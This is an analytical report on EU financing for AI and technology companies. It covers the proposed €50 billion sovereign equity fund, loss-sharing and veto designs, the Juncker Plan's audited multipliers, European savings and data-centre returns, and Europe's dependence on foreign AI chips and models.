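The European Innovation Council supports young companies with new technology that most private investors consider too risky. The Scaleup Europe Fund is for companies that already have a product and want to grow. When the Commission was planning the fund in 2025, it meant to fill a "clear funding gap" for companies that needed more than €100 million, according to *EU plans new Scaleup Europe Fund for AI and quantum tech* (Gülen, 2025). A Commission official now says that what is missing is investments larger than either instrument can offer.

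The Scaleup Europe Fund is the best available guide to how quickly STEF could start. Von der Leyen announced the fund in September 2025, and the Commission was aiming for first investments in spring 2026, according to The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025). Investments began that autumn with the Finnish satellite company ICEYE, a little over a year after the announcement, which is quick by EU standards. STEF will probably take longer because it needs a new law, depends on an unfinished budget and has to raise ten times as much.

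The early investors considering the smaller fund included the Spanish holding company Criteria Caixa, the Novo Nordisk Foundation and Denmark's EIFO, according to PE Insights' *EU launches €5bn fund to back European scale-ups*. Some of the private money might come from investors like the first two, but EIFO is a state investment fund, so the outside investors in an EU fund are not always private.

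Other public money reaches companies indirectly. In 2023 the EU launched a €3.75 billion "fund of funds", which invests in venture capital funds that then choose the companies. The European Investment Bank's *Europe launches €80 billion investment alliance to scale up tech leaders* (2026) describes another effort, an alliance led by the EIB Group that aims to mobilise up to €80 billion. STEF, by contrast, would take large stakes in companies directly.

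### One company's funding rounds

A fast-growing company raises money by selling new shares several times, in what investors call funding rounds. Each round reduces the existing owners' stake.

| Round | Money raised | Value of the company afterwards | Founders' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | €40 million | €100 million | 60% |
| First products | €300 million | €1.2 billion | 45% |
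| Factory | €1.5 billion | €6 billion | 34% |

In the first round, the European Innovation Council invests €20 million and a private venture capital fund matches it. Each owns 20% of the company.

A few years later the company has working machines and needs €300 million to sell them, ten times the European Innovation Council's maximum. The Scaleup Europe Fund provides €150 million and private investors provide the rest. The new shares make up a quarter of the company, so every earlier owner's share falls by a quarter.

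The factory costs €1.5 billion. Even if the Scaleup Europe Fund invests its full €300 million again, the company needs another €1.2 billion. Without STEF, that money might come from an American investor, who would own 20% of the company and become its largest shareholder after the founders. The investor may leave the company where it is, but it will probably want a seat on the board, and it may later prefer a listing in New York or a sale to an American buyer.

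STEF could invest €600 million for 10% of the company, and European pension funds and insurers could take another 10%. The founders' share would still fall to 34%, because they have to sell the same number of shares with or without STEF, just to different buyers.

The Quantum Act would make this difference more important. Its strong European preference would let public bodies buy quantum technology only from companies that nobody outside the EU controls, or from approved foreign partners. A 20% stake probably wouldn't give the American investor control, but a larger stake or a veto over major decisions might. The company could then lose its public customers in Europe, even if it needed the investment to serve them. If this rule took effect before STEF could invest, some quantum companies would find it harder to raise money than they do today.

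### Choosing companies and sharing losses

The Commission and the other founding investors planned to choose an outside manager for the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Swedish private equity firm EQT now runs. The same arrangement for STEF would keep ministers out of individual decisions. But a private manager looks for profit, and STEF is supposed to take risks that others avoid. One official told the Financial Times that STEF would make long-term, stable investments in risky assets, the complete opposite of what the EU normally does.

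A public manager, such as the European Investment Fund, could accept lower returns but would face more political pressure, because governments that contribute will want investments in their own countries. Suppose a French and a German company are building similar quantum computers, and €1 billion would allow one of them to catch up with its American rivals. Giving each €500 million might satisfy both governments but leave both companies too small to catch up. Published criteria and a ban on national quotas would reduce this risk, though governments could still lobby informally.

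Private money is another check on political selection, because if investors supply six of every seven euros, they can refuse to join a fund that chooses companies badly. But relying on private investors also makes the official's promise hard to keep. Most pension funds and insurers will not put large sums into risky assets for many years unless they expect a good return or someone else covers part of their losses.

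The two basic ways of sharing losses give very different results. Suppose STEF raises €50 billion, with €7 billion from public bodies and €43 billion from private investors, and then loses €10 billion.

| Rule | Public loss | Private loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone loses in proportion | €1.4 billion (20% of public money) | €8.6 billion (20% of private money) |
| Public money covers the first losses | €7 billion (100%) | €3 billion (7%) |

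Private investors would find the second rule much more attractive, and it might be the only way to reach six private euros for every public one. But the public money would be gone once the fund had lost 14% of its value. In return for that risk, taxpayers should get more than their proportional share of any profits, which would make the fund less attractive to private investors.

The choice also matters for state aid. When a government invests on the same terms as private investors, EU law normally treats the investment as an ordinary commercial decision. If national money covers the first losses, private investors receive an advantage, which the Commission would probably have to examine as aid. These rules do not cover money that the Commission manages directly, because it does not come from a member state. A fund that combined the two would therefore have to be structured so that the national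 part meets the state aid rules. Because the Commission would both help design the fund and judge the aid in it, a rival company that considered the result unfair might challenge it in the EU's courts.

### Voting rights and foreign buyers

The Commission wants STEF's stakes to keep technology companies based in Europe, according to *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* (Kitson, 2026). But a stake doesn't guarantee this. If STEF owned 10% of the invented quantum company, it could vote against moving the headquarters to California, but the other shareholders could outvote it.

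A veto over a sale or a move would be more effective, but also expensive. Suppose an American company offers €9 billion for the quantum company and the best European offer is €7 billion. If STEF blocks the American bid, it gets €200 million less for its 10% stake, and the other shareholders lose €1.8 billion. Investors who expect this would pay less for shares from the start, so the veto would make it harder to raise the private money the fund depends on.

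EU law also limits government vetoes over company sales. The EU's Court of Justice has struck down several "golden shares", special rights that governments kept in privatised companies, because they restricted the free movement of capital. A veto that applied only to foreign takeovers with a clear security risk would be easier to defend than one that applied to every sale.

STEF could instead have a right to match any foreign offer. The other shareholders would then get the full price, and the company would stay European-owned. But buying the remaining 90% at the American price would cost €8.1 billion, or 16% of a €50 billion fund. STEF could afford this only a few times, and it would end up owning whole companies, which is a different job from helping them grow. National governments can already screen foreign takeovers for security risks, so the fund may do more good by reducing companies'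 need for foreign money than by trying to stop sales.

### Does Europe need another large investor?

The argument for STEF is that too few European investors can take part in very large funding rounds. According to Stanciuc, Virkkunen argued that companies shouldn't have to move abroad to find money. Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, according to the Financial Times, although it accounts for roughly 16% of the world economy.

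The figures for quantum technology support her. European governments have announced €8.6 billion of public funding, more than the €5.3 billion announced in the United States. But in 2025 private investors put about €7 billion into American quantum start-ups and €1.1 billion into those in the EU. A lack of companies to invest in does not easily explain the difference, since Europe has about a third of the world's quantum companies. The European Parliament's *Quantum act* (2026), a briefing published just before the proposal, also describes more private investment as key to Europe's ambitions in the field.

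The shortage of money might still be partly a result of having too few customers. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, describes a circle in which buyers hesitate until products are mature, and investors hesitate until companies have credible prospects of revenue. It also considers Europe's venture capital markets too fragmented to bear so much risk. CEPS still sees a role for equity, and suggested a public fund for quantum companies within InvestEU, an existing EU investment programme. But even a well-funded company will eventually run out of money if it has no customers. The Quantum Act's procurement rule could help if public bodies actually buy the machines.

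Quantum companies could also absorb only a limited amount of money. If STEF invested €50 billion over seven years, it would spend about €7 billion a year, more than six times what all EU quantum start-ups raised in 2025. Most of the money would therefore have to go to AI, chips and other technologies.

HedgeCo Insights warns that a badly governed fund could distort valuations or displace private investors. In the factory round, €600 million buys 10% of a company worth €6 billion. If STEF's arrival pushes the value to €7.5 billion, the same money buys only 8%, and a private European fund might decide the price is too high and withdraw. STEF would then have replaced an investor it was supposed to attract, and its investment would add little to what the company could have raised without it.

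This risk is smallest in the rounds STEF is meant for. Few European investors can put more than €300 million into one company, so the fund would mostly displace American or Asian investors, which is part of its purpose. The risk would be much greater if STEF also made smaller investments, because it would then compete with the Scaleup Europe Fund and private venture capital. Its managers may be tempted to do this if they can't find enough companies that need very large sums. A minimum investment of €300 million would prevent this, but it would concentrate the fund's money in fewer companies.

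## Can €500 billion be raised mainly from private investors?

Private investors could probably supply most of the €500 billion, but only if public bodies put in more than the EU budget is likely to offer. The EU tried to mobilise the same amount through a programme that ran from 2015 to 2022, and reported that it had succeeded. About two-thirds of the money was private, but the EU's auditors later found that the reported total was too high. The programme also covered the whole economy, not just AI.

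### How public money attracts private money

Suppose an AI data centre costs €100 million. It has a 60% chance of finding enough customers, in which case it will be worth €150 million to its owners after a few years. If it doesn't find them, it will be worth only €50 million. The expected value is 0.6 × 150 + 0.4 × 50 = €110 million, a return of 10%. A pension fund that wants 15% for taking this much risk won't invest.

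If a public bank invested €20 million **on equal terms**, private investors would put in the other €80 million and own 80% of the data centre. Their expected return would still be 10%, and they would still lose half their money if the project failed. This helps mainly when a project is too large for the private investors available, or when they trust the public bank to have checked it properly.

The pension fund would be more interested if the public €20 million **absorbed the first losses**. If the project failed, the public bank would lose its entire €20 million, and private investors would lose €30 million instead of €40 million. Their expected payout would rise from €88 million to €92 million, a return of 15%. The public bank's expected payout would fall by the same €4 million, to €18 million, so it would expect to lose €2 million.

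A public body could instead **promise to buy computing time**, as the EU and member states plan to do with the gigafactories. If customers stayed away, a €20 million contract would raise the value of the data centre from €50 million to €70 million. It would add nothing if the data centre filled up without it, because it would only replace other customers. Private investors would have to provide the full €100 million, but they could expect an 18% return.

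| Public support | Private money | Expected return | Private loss if the project fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100 million | 10% | 50% |
| €20 million on equal terms | €80 million | 10% | 50% |
| €20 million absorbs the first losses | €80 million | 15% | 37.5% |
| €20 million contract for computing time | €100 million | 18% | 30% |

The contract looks best for investors, but its cost to taxpayers depends on whether public bodies need the computing time. The contract costs almost nothing extra if universities and ministries would have bought the time anyway, but the whole €20 million is a subsidy if they leave it unused.

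The multiplier is 5 with each kind of support, because €20 million of public money backs a €100 million project. It would also be 5 if the private investors would have accepted 10% without support. In that case, the public money that absorbed their losses would only have raised their profits.

### How much public money would it take?

The calculation is simple:

public money needed = €500 billion ÷ multiplier

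The best precedent for a high multiplier is the European Fund for Strategic Investments, usually called the Juncker Plan after Jean-Claude Juncker, the Commission president who launched it. InvestEU replaced the fund in 2021.

| Multiplier | Public money needed | Programmes with a similar multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | €250 billion | InvestAI's proposed gigafactory fund (minimum aim) |
| 3 | €167 billion | AI gigafactories (planned) |
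| 5 | €100 billion | Money for technology companies announced on 9 November 2026 (mostly intentions) |
| 10 | €50 billion | Juncker Plan after the auditors' corrections (about 11) |
| 15 | €33 billion | Juncker Plan's target (it reported 16) and InvestEU's original forecast (17) |

Even if the whole digital window of the next budget went to AI investment, the €51.5 billion that the Commission proposed for it would need a multiplier of almost 10 to reach €500 billion, and the roughly €43 billion left under Costa's draft would need nearly 12.

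The Commission's own plans for AI assume much lower multipliers. It plans for a multiplier of 3 for the gigafactories and hopes for 7 for the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund. At those rates, raising €500 billion would require €71 billion to €167 billion of public money. National governments and the EIB Group would have to provide whatever the EU budget didn't.

The EU has to set aside only part of a guarantee in cash, whereas a fund that buys shares needs the full amount when it invests. A plan built on guarantees would therefore strain the budget less, but it would do little for young companies that need equity.

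### The Juncker Plan

The Commission and the EIB Group launched the Juncker Plan in 2015, after EU investment had fallen by about 15% following the financial crisis. According to AK EUROPA, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, the original aim was to turn €21 billion into €315 billion of investment. In 2017 the EU extended the programme and raised the target to €500 billion.

The public backing for the larger target was €33.5 billion, made up of a €26 billion guarantee from the EU budget and €7.5 billion of the EIB's own money. The European Court of Auditors' *The European Fund for Strategic Investments* (2025), a report by the EU's external auditor, describes how this was supposed to grow in two steps:

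1. The guarantee protected the EIB Group against losses, so it could take more risk. It was expected to provide about €100 billion in loans and other financing, three times the original backing.
2. Companies, banks and public bodies would add about €400 billion to the same projects, bringing the total to €500 billion.

The Juncker Plan used two of the methods described above. The EU guarantee absorbed all first losses on the EIB's main loan portfolio, and the EU and the EIB shared the risk equally on the bank's main portfolio of infrastructure equity.

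At the end of 2022, the EIB Group reported €503 billion of mobilised investment. A year later the figure had fallen to €495 billion because some borrowers had cancelled their financing or used less than agreed. Of the €495 billion, €332 billion was private, and the rest, about a third, evidently came from the EIB Group and other public sources.

If all of that €163 billion counts as public money, the multiplier drops from 16 to 3. This count is harsh, since borrowers have to repay the EIB's loans, but it better shows how much finance public institutions would have to arrange. If Europe raised the €500 billion for AI in the same proportions, private investors would provide about €335 billion and public institutions about €165 billion.

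### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors estimated that the €503 billion was €131 billion too high.

| Reason | Overstatement |
|---|---|
| Money had not yet reached companies | €77.4 billion |
| Other EU programmes had mobilised the investment | €46.1 billion |
| The EIB had not deducted cancelled financing | €7.4 billion |
| The EIB had not updated figures for completed projects | −€2.2 billion |
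| The two parts of the programme used different reporting dates | €2.0 billion |

The largest item was based on €7.8 billion that banks and investment funds had not yet passed on to companies. The EIB Group multiplied this by about ten to estimate the total investment it would eventually lead to, and counted the result as already mobilised. Some delay is normal because investment funds often take years to spend their money, but the equivalent amount was still €77.1 billion at the end of 2023.

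The second item came from guarantees for loans to small companies, which combined Juncker Plan money with other EU programmes. The rules allowed the Juncker Plan to count only €3.4 billion of these guarantees, but the EIB Group counted €5.3 billion, along with all the investment those guarantees had supported.

The corrected total is about €372 billion, or 11 times the public backing. The auditors still concluded that the programme had contributed substantially to closing Europe's investment gap. Estimates for individual projects could be further off. AK EUROPA describes one project for which the EIB had assumed a multiplier of 30 and the auditors found 8.

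A corrected total still doesn't show how much investment would have happened anyway. In an earlier audit, from 2019, the European Court of Auditors found that nearly a third of the infrastructure and innovation projects could have found money without the Juncker Plan, though on less favourable terms. If a third of the €372 billion would have been invested anyway, the additional investment would be about €250 billion and the multiplier about 7. This estimate is rough because the finding was based on the number of projects, not their value, and covered only one part of the programme.

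The banks and funds that passed the money on were more positive. Eleven of the 12 equity funds the auditors questioned for the 2025 report said the European Investment Fund's participation had attracted other investors. Ten of 19 lenders said the programme let them finance projects they would otherwise have had to refuse. However, these institutions benefited from the support, and the sample wasn't statistically representative.

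The guarantee has also cost the EU little so far, with only €309 million paid out by the end of 2023. Either the EU helped good projects at little cost, or many of the projects weren't risky enough to need help. More losses could follow, as some of the supported financing runs until 2080.

### How the Commission and the EIB replied

The Commission and the EIB rejected much of the criticism in 2019. The EIB's president disputed the auditors' methods, and the Commission said the auditors lacked "the full picture", according to Science|Business' *Auditors say Commission and EIB exaggerated benefits of the Juncker Plan* (2019).

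In 2025 the Commission accepted most of the auditors' recommendations in full or in part. The Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No. 07/2025* (2025) attributes most of the remaining disagreement to method. The Commission counts investment it expects under signed contracts, while the auditors count only money that has reached companies. The Commission also argued that when several EU programmes support the same loan, their effects are hard to separate.

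The Commission's method is reasonable for forecasting investment, but it is a poor measure of what Europe already has, because a signed contract with an investment fund doesn't yet provide the computing power to train AI models. If the Commission used the same method for the €500 billion, it could announce that Europe had reached the target years before all the data centres had opened.

The two sides also disagreed about how to count projects that support had only made larger. The Juncker Plan counted their full cost. The Commission replied that the programme's rules did not provide for counting only part of a project, and that it lacked the data for a full study of what would have happened without the programme. The EIB also acknowledges in its own method that cause and effect "cannot be conclusively proven". For future programmes, the Commission is willing to consider surveys or structured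 interviews, which would be better than nothing but would still rely on what recipients say about their own plans.

### InvestEU and the problem of a single industry

The Commission originally expected InvestEU to trigger €650 billion of investment with €38 billion of guarantees, according to the Bulgarian Industrial Association (2019). The programme has mobilised €400 billion so far, according to the joint press release *Commission and EIB Group increase financial support for the EU economy*, which also announced another €22 billion of financing. The Commission and EIB Group run most of the programme themselves, so this figure deserves some of the same caution as the Juncker Plan's. However, the total is easier to check because the Commission publishes how much of InvestEU's signed financing has not yet reached companies.

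The Juncker Plan and InvestEU both spread their money across the economy. Only 10% of the Juncker Plan's signed financing, €8.8 billion, went to information and communication technology. The rest went to power grids, transport, small companies, research and other areas. Von der Leyen's plan would have to attract a similar total, €500 billion, to a single industry.

AI data centres would probably have a lower multiplier than loans to small companies. Under the Juncker Plan, one guarantee on such loans had a reported multiplier of 29, partly because the figure included other programmes' money, but the EIB's ordinary investment loans had a multiplier of only about 11.5. A bank with thousands of small loans can expect most of them to do well even if some fail. AI data centres depend on the same customers and chips, so many could lose money at once if demand is weaker than expected.

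### The EIB's alliance of investors

In July 2026 the EIB Group launched the second phase of the European Tech Champions Initiative, the alliance that aims to mobilise up to €80 billion. Its central fund of funds has a target of up to €15 billion, of which the EIB Group would provide up to €1.25 billion, according to the European Investment Bank. The fund would invest in more than 100 venture capital and growth funds, which would raise more money from other investors and then buy shares in over 1,500 European companies.

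The first phase was much smaller, with €3.9 billion from the EIB Group and six countries. It invested in 15 "mega-funds" of at least €1 billion each and almost doubled the number of such funds in Europe, according to the European Investment Fund's flyer *European Tech Champions Initiative* (2026). So this type of programme can attract investors. But it supports technology companies of every kind, and its successes include both DeepL, which makes AI translation software, and Perk, a business travel platform.

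On 9 November, four days before the Dublin meeting, the EIB Group announced more than €10 billion for fast-growing technology companies. Fourteen institutional investors, including the Dutch pension manager APG and the Spanish bank BBVA, had said they intended to invest more than €8 billion of this, while seven member states were committing around €2 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026).

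| Sum | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Total investment | Up to €80 billion | Aim |
| Fund of funds | Up to €15 billion | Fundraising target |
| EIB Group's share | Up to €1.25 billion | Announced maximum |
| Fourteen institutional investors | Over €8 billion | Declared intention |
| Seven member states | About €2 billion | Commitment |

The €8 billion is for European technology companies in general, and the investors don't have to put it into the EIB's fund. It includes money from France's Tibi initiative, according to onvista's *EU-Förderbank* (2026). Tibi is an existing scheme that steers French institutional investors towards technology, so some of the money may not be new.

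All 27 governments backed the initiative in July, but by November only seven were paying into the fund's first round. Germany is contributing €250 million and Luxembourg €50 million. Paperjam's *Tech Champions* puts the money for the fund at more than €2.17 billion, about 14% of the €15 billion target. If each euro led to as much investment as the EIB Group hopes, €2.17 billion would produce about €12 billion of investment, compared with €80 billion from the full €15 billion. More investors can still join, and the EIB Group expected to make its first investment decisions within weeks.

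In September, the Commission and the EIB Group also tried to make such promises more systematic by launching the European Institutional Investors Pact, which is meant to make it easier for pension funds, banks and insurers to back European technology funds. The pact is voluntary, and 13 investors had stated their intentions when it began, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU investors pact seeks to unlock €20 billion for tech scale-ups* (2026). The €20 billion in the headline simply combines the target for the EIB's fund with the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund.

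### Does Europe have enough savings?

Europeans have enough savings to supply €500 billion. According to Digital Watch, Virkkunen said in May that they hold more than €30 trillion in private savings, so €500 billion would be less than 2% of the total. Von der Leyen said in March 2025 that Europeans save €1.4 trillion a year, compared with $800 billion for American households, according to EU Reporter's *EU leaders discuss competitiveness and defence proposals*. Spread over seven years, the €500 billion would take about 5% of each year's new savings.

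Most of those savings, however, are in bank accounts, and banks already lend this money to home buyers and companies. Banks also have to be ready to repay depositors at short notice, so it is dangerous for them to tie up too much of it in young companies. A bank can lend to a data centre with reliable customers, but AI chips are poor security for a long loan because they lose much of their value within a few years.

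Insurers and pension funds are better suited to long investments, but rules limit the risks they can take. The EU's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year. The standard formula assumes that unlisted shares could lose about 49% of their value in such a year, or 22% if the insurer meets strict conditions for holding them long term. An insurer that buys €100 million of shares in a private AI company could need up to €49 million of its own capital to cover the risk, before any allowance for diversification. These rules protect policyholders, and loosening them would shift some of the AI plan's risk to people with life insurance.

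Pension funds must invest prudently in the interests of their members, and some countries set stricter limits. Most large pension funds are in a few countries, such as the Netherlands, Denmark and Sweden. Most other member states pay pensions mainly from current contributions, which leaves no large pool of money to invest.

The market for large technology investments is small compared with these savings. According to the EIF, investors put about €15 billion a year into late-stage venture capital in Europe and €85 billion in the United States. Raising all of the €500 billion as venture capital over seven years would require Europe's late-stage market to become almost six times as large. Data centres and chip factories can instead use loans and the profits of large companies, but European model developers would need a much bigger late-stage market than they have now.

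The Savings and Investments Union is meant to help. Von der Leyen said in March 2025 that much of Europe's savings ends up in markets elsewhere, especially the United States, because Europe's own capital market is fragmented, complicated and slow. An investor buying shares in several EU countries may have to deal with different tax procedures and insolvency laws. EU leaders welcomed the Commission's plan that month, but 20 months later, in Dublin, von der Leyen was still calling on the EU to complete it.

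The hardest parts depend on national governments. Virkkunen said that Europe would need tax incentives and supportive pension policies to redirect savings, and member states control both. Tax incentives also cost public money that doesn't appear in the multiplier. A 10% tax credit for savers who put €100 billion into European technology funds would cost governments €10 billion in revenue.

### Would investors earn enough?

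Investors sent European savings to the United States partly because they expected better returns there. Easier cross-border investment won't bring the money back if European data centres earn too little.

A 100-megawatt AI data centre would cost €4 billion at the French estimate of €40 billion per gigawatt. To compare the main risks, this example assumes that €3 billion goes on equipment that lasts five years and €1 billion on buildings that last 20, so depreciation is €650 million a year. It also assumes that staff and maintenance cost €150 million a year and that the centre earns €1.3 billion a year when it is full.

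| Situation | Profit per year | Return on €4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full, electricity at €100 per megawatt-hour | €412 million | 10.3% |
| Full, electricity at €50 per megawatt-hour | €456 million | 11.4% |
| 80% full, electricity at €100 | €170 million | 4.2% |
| Full, but customers pay 20% less, electricity at €100 | €152 million | 3.8% |

European industry usually pays much more for electricity than American industry does. In this example, halving the electricity price raises the return by only about one percentage point, because the chips cost so much more than the power. Expensive electricity is therefore probably not a decisive disadvantage for AI. It matters more for ordinary data centres, which have cheaper equipment.

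Demand makes a much bigger difference, but the evidence on it is mixed. Deutsche Telekom's Munich centre is fully booked, but the company's chief executive worries that a much larger gigafactory could have unused capacity. Falling prices are a separate risk. When a new generation of chips does the same work more cheaply, owners of older chips have to lower their prices, even if their data centres are full.

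A public contract for a fifth of the capacity would protect the example data centre against losing a fifth of its customers, but the gigafactory contracts are smaller. At the prices assumed here and 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, a large site would have to earn around €800 million to €1 billion a year from its first 40,000 chips. Public purchases of €80 million a year would cover about a tenth of that, and the owners would have to find private customers for the rest.

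Investors became more nervous about AI in the weeks around the Dublin meeting. On 5 November the technology-heavy US Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5%, ending the day about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections would slow data centre construction. After another fall on 4 December, the index was slightly below its 5 November level, according to Xinhua.

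A fall of this size doesn't show that AI investments will lose money, and it could help some European buyers. If American companies order fewer chips, prices and waiting times may drop. Public funds could also buy stakes in European companies more cheaply.

Lower share prices make it more expensive for companies to raise money. A company worth €10 billion can raise €1 billion by selling shares worth 10% of its value. If its value falls by a quarter, it has to sell 13% to raise the same amount, and its existing owners may prefer to postpone a planned data centre. Private investors also tend to want more protection against losses when markets are falling, which lowers the multiplier that governments hope will be high. The non-binding private pledges under InvestAI were made well before the sell-off.

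## Would the investment make Europe less dependent?

The investment would reduce Europe's dependence far more in some parts of the AI supply chain than in others. Within about five years, €500 billion could pay for many more data centres, stronger cloud companies and a European model good enough to fall back on. It could not give Europe its own supply of advanced AI chips, and roughly half of the money spent on an AI data centre goes to the foreign companies that sell these chips.

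### Ownership, legal control and continuity

A European hospital that uses AI to read scans can depend on foreign companies in three ways, and an investment may fix one without changing the others.

Owners receive the profits and decide where to invest next. European investors have yet to match some of the large, risky investments that foreign investors make in technology, according to the steering note for the Dublin meeting, described in EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026).

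Legal control is about which governments can give a supplier orders. American law can require an American cloud company to hand over data it stores in Frankfurt. It can also apply to European companies. ASML is Dutch, but its most advanced machines contain American parts, so the US government has some influence over who may buy them.

Continuity is how long the hospital could keep reading scans if a supplier withdrew. The times below are rough estimates.

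| What the supplier stops providing | When the hospital would notice |
|---|---|
| A model that the hospital uses over the internet | At once |
| Cloud computing | At once, or after a notice period |
| Software updates and repairs | After weeks or months |
| New AI chips | After several years, as the old ones wear out or fall behind |

Europe is less exposed to a US cutoff when it owns American chips than when it rents American AI models. If the United States stopped selling AI chips to Europe, the ones Europe already owned would keep running. But a hospital that rents an American model could lose it as soon as the provider cut off access.

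### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the American developer Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models became available again on 1 July.

Stanciuc reported in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (2026) that sovereignty was Europe's main concern as the G7 summit in Evian and the VivaTech conference in Paris opened that week. At VivaTech, the French and German economy and digital ministers warned that Europe must quickly build genuine technological sovereignty or be left a spectator (Davies, 2026).

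The order probably did little practical damage. If the two models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had announced on 9 June, customers had had only three days to build on them. The order covered only the most advanced models, so companies using older ones could presumably carry on as before. But it showed that a supplier can lose the right to serve its customers even when it has no dispute with them, and a longer or wider order would do much more harm.

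A European-owned data centre would not have protected customers, because Anthropic doesn't publish the files needed to run its models, so customers can use them only with the company's cooperation. A European cloud service reselling the same models would not have helped either. Switching to another American developer would have been only a partial solution. Lawfare reported that OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

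A second model outside American control would have helped, together with enough computing capacity to run it. The model need not be European, because some developers, including Chinese ones, publish their models' files, and a hospital that has downloaded them can keep using them even if the developer later withdraws them. The hospital would still have to test the model for security and accuracy before relying on it, which is hard to do during a cut-off.

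### The layers of supply

The table gives Europe's position in each layer and what new money could and could not change by about 2031. The last two columns are judgements, not forecasts from a source.

| Layer | Europe's position | What money could change | What would probably remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 10% of the world market, almost nothing in advanced AI chips | More chip designers, more factories for cars and industry | Dependence on American designs and Taiwanese factories |
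| Data centres | 12 gigawatts in 2025, but only about 5% of the world's AI compute | Several times more AI capacity | Foreign chips inside them |
| Power | Prices up to two or three times those in the United States and China | New generation and stronger grids | Long waits for connections |
| Cloud services | 15% of the EU market in 2022, with five American companies at the top in 2026 | European services for governments and sensitive data | American leadership in the wider market |
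| Models | Mistral, behind the American and Chinese leaders | A good fallback model | The cost of staying at the frontier |
| Applications | 37% of companies use AI, with strengths in industrial software | Much wider use | American office software |

Chips are the hardest layer to change. A new factory takes years to build and longer to run well, and Europe has little experience of making the most advanced processors. The only European site that comes close, near Dublin, belongs to the American company Intel. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, plans to start production in Dresden in 2027, but the factory will make older types of chips for cars and industry. Money could help European companies design AI chips sooner than Europe could build factories to make them, but the companies would probably still have the chips made in Taiwan, as the French company SiPearl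 has done with its processor for the JUPITER supercomputer.

The growth of AI also makes the Commission's target for chips harder to reach. AI-related components will make up over 70% of the semiconductor market by 2030, according to *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioner Jørgensen*. The Commission wants the EU to have 20% of the whole market by then. If Europe sold no AI-related components, it would need two-thirds of the rest of the market to reach that target. Even with 5% of the AI-related part, it would need 55% of the rest.

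Investment can expand data centres much faster. The seven gigafactories would more than double the computing power of the EU's network of 19 AI factories, McNeil reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The Commission wants them to let Europe train frontier models without depending on the United States, but their chips will still come from America, as Stan pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026). The gigafactories would not make Europe independent, but their owners could keep using the chips they already had if the United States cut Europe off.

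European cloud providers lack customers at least as much as they lack data centres. In a June report to the European Parliament, which McNeil quotes, the Commission warned that dependence on the largest foreign providers exposes data to access by other countries and carries "risks to service continuity". Virkkunen cited the Commission's €180 million tender for sovereign cloud services as proof that reliable European providers exist. The tender shows that they can serve a demanding public customer, but it is worth less than a thousandth of the €264 billion that Europe spends each year on foreign proprietary digital products and services. Even with cheap European data centres available, a bank that has built its systems around an American company's databases and security tools would have to rewrite much of its software before it could switch.

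Europe's main developer, Mistral, runs one of the largest AI data centres in the EU but hasn't kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek, according to McNeil. More money would help it train larger models, but the funding would have to continue because a model that cost billions to train can be out of date a year later.

The outlook is best in applications. Companies like Siemens and SAP already supply software to factories and offices around the world, and the French and Dutch governments count AI built into machines and vehicles among Europe's strengths. But a European application that relies on an American model stops working if that model becomes unavailable.

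### Where would €1 billion go?

If investors spend €1 billion on a European-owned AI data centre, the amount going to foreign chip suppliers can be estimated by comparing different organisations' cost figures per gigawatt. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques' figure of about €40 billion very probably includes chips, while the €17 billion implied by Implement's estimate and the €3.8 billion implied by the Commission's mostly cover buildings and power. Subtracting each of the two lower figures from €40 billion leaves €23–36 billion for computing equipment, or about 58–90% of the total.

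The example uses 75% and assumes that 70% of the equipment budget buys AI chips. The shares going abroad in the other rows are also assumptions.

| Spending | Amount | Share going abroad | Money going abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | €525 million | 100% | €525 million |
| Servers, storage and network equipment | €225 million | 80% | €180 million |
| Power and cooling equipment | €150 million | 20% | €30 million |
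| Land, construction and grid connection | €100 million | 0% | €0 |
| **Total** | **€1 billion** | **74%** | **€735 million** |

About half of the €1 billion would therefore go to foreign chip suppliers, and almost three-quarters would leave Europe. The chip suppliers' share could be between €350 million and €720 million, depending on how much of the budget goes to equipment and how much of the equipment budget goes to chips.

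The gigafactory plan gives a similar result. Under the tender, four medium and three large sites would together have the equivalent of at least 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the total cost is about €30 billion, that is €50,000 per chip. McNeil and Stan instead give a figure of at least 100,000 chips per site, or 700,000 in total, which would lower the cost to about €43,000 per chip. H100s have typically sold for €25,000 or more, so chips would take roughly half to three-fifths of the budget. That share would be lower if newer chips can do the same work for less, as they may.

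Europe relies less on foreign suppliers for power and cooling equipment because it has strong manufacturers such as Schneider Electric and Siemens. A little of the money spent on chips also returns to Europe, since TSMC's factories use machines from the Dutch company ASML. But Nvidia keeps around 70% of its revenue as gross profit, so most of what a European buyer pays for its chips doesn't go to the companies that manufacture them.

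If €300 billion of the €500 billion went on AI data centres, foreign chip suppliers would receive about €158 billion, more than the €120 billion the Commission wants for semiconductors in Europe.

The data centres can still be worth building even though much of the equipment inside them isn't European. Their owners get several years of computing that nobody can easily switch off, and the buildings and grid connections will still be there if a European chip becomes available.

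### Power, grid connections and permits

Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to the Commission report that McNeil cites. For AI data centres, getting a grid connection is a bigger problem than the price.

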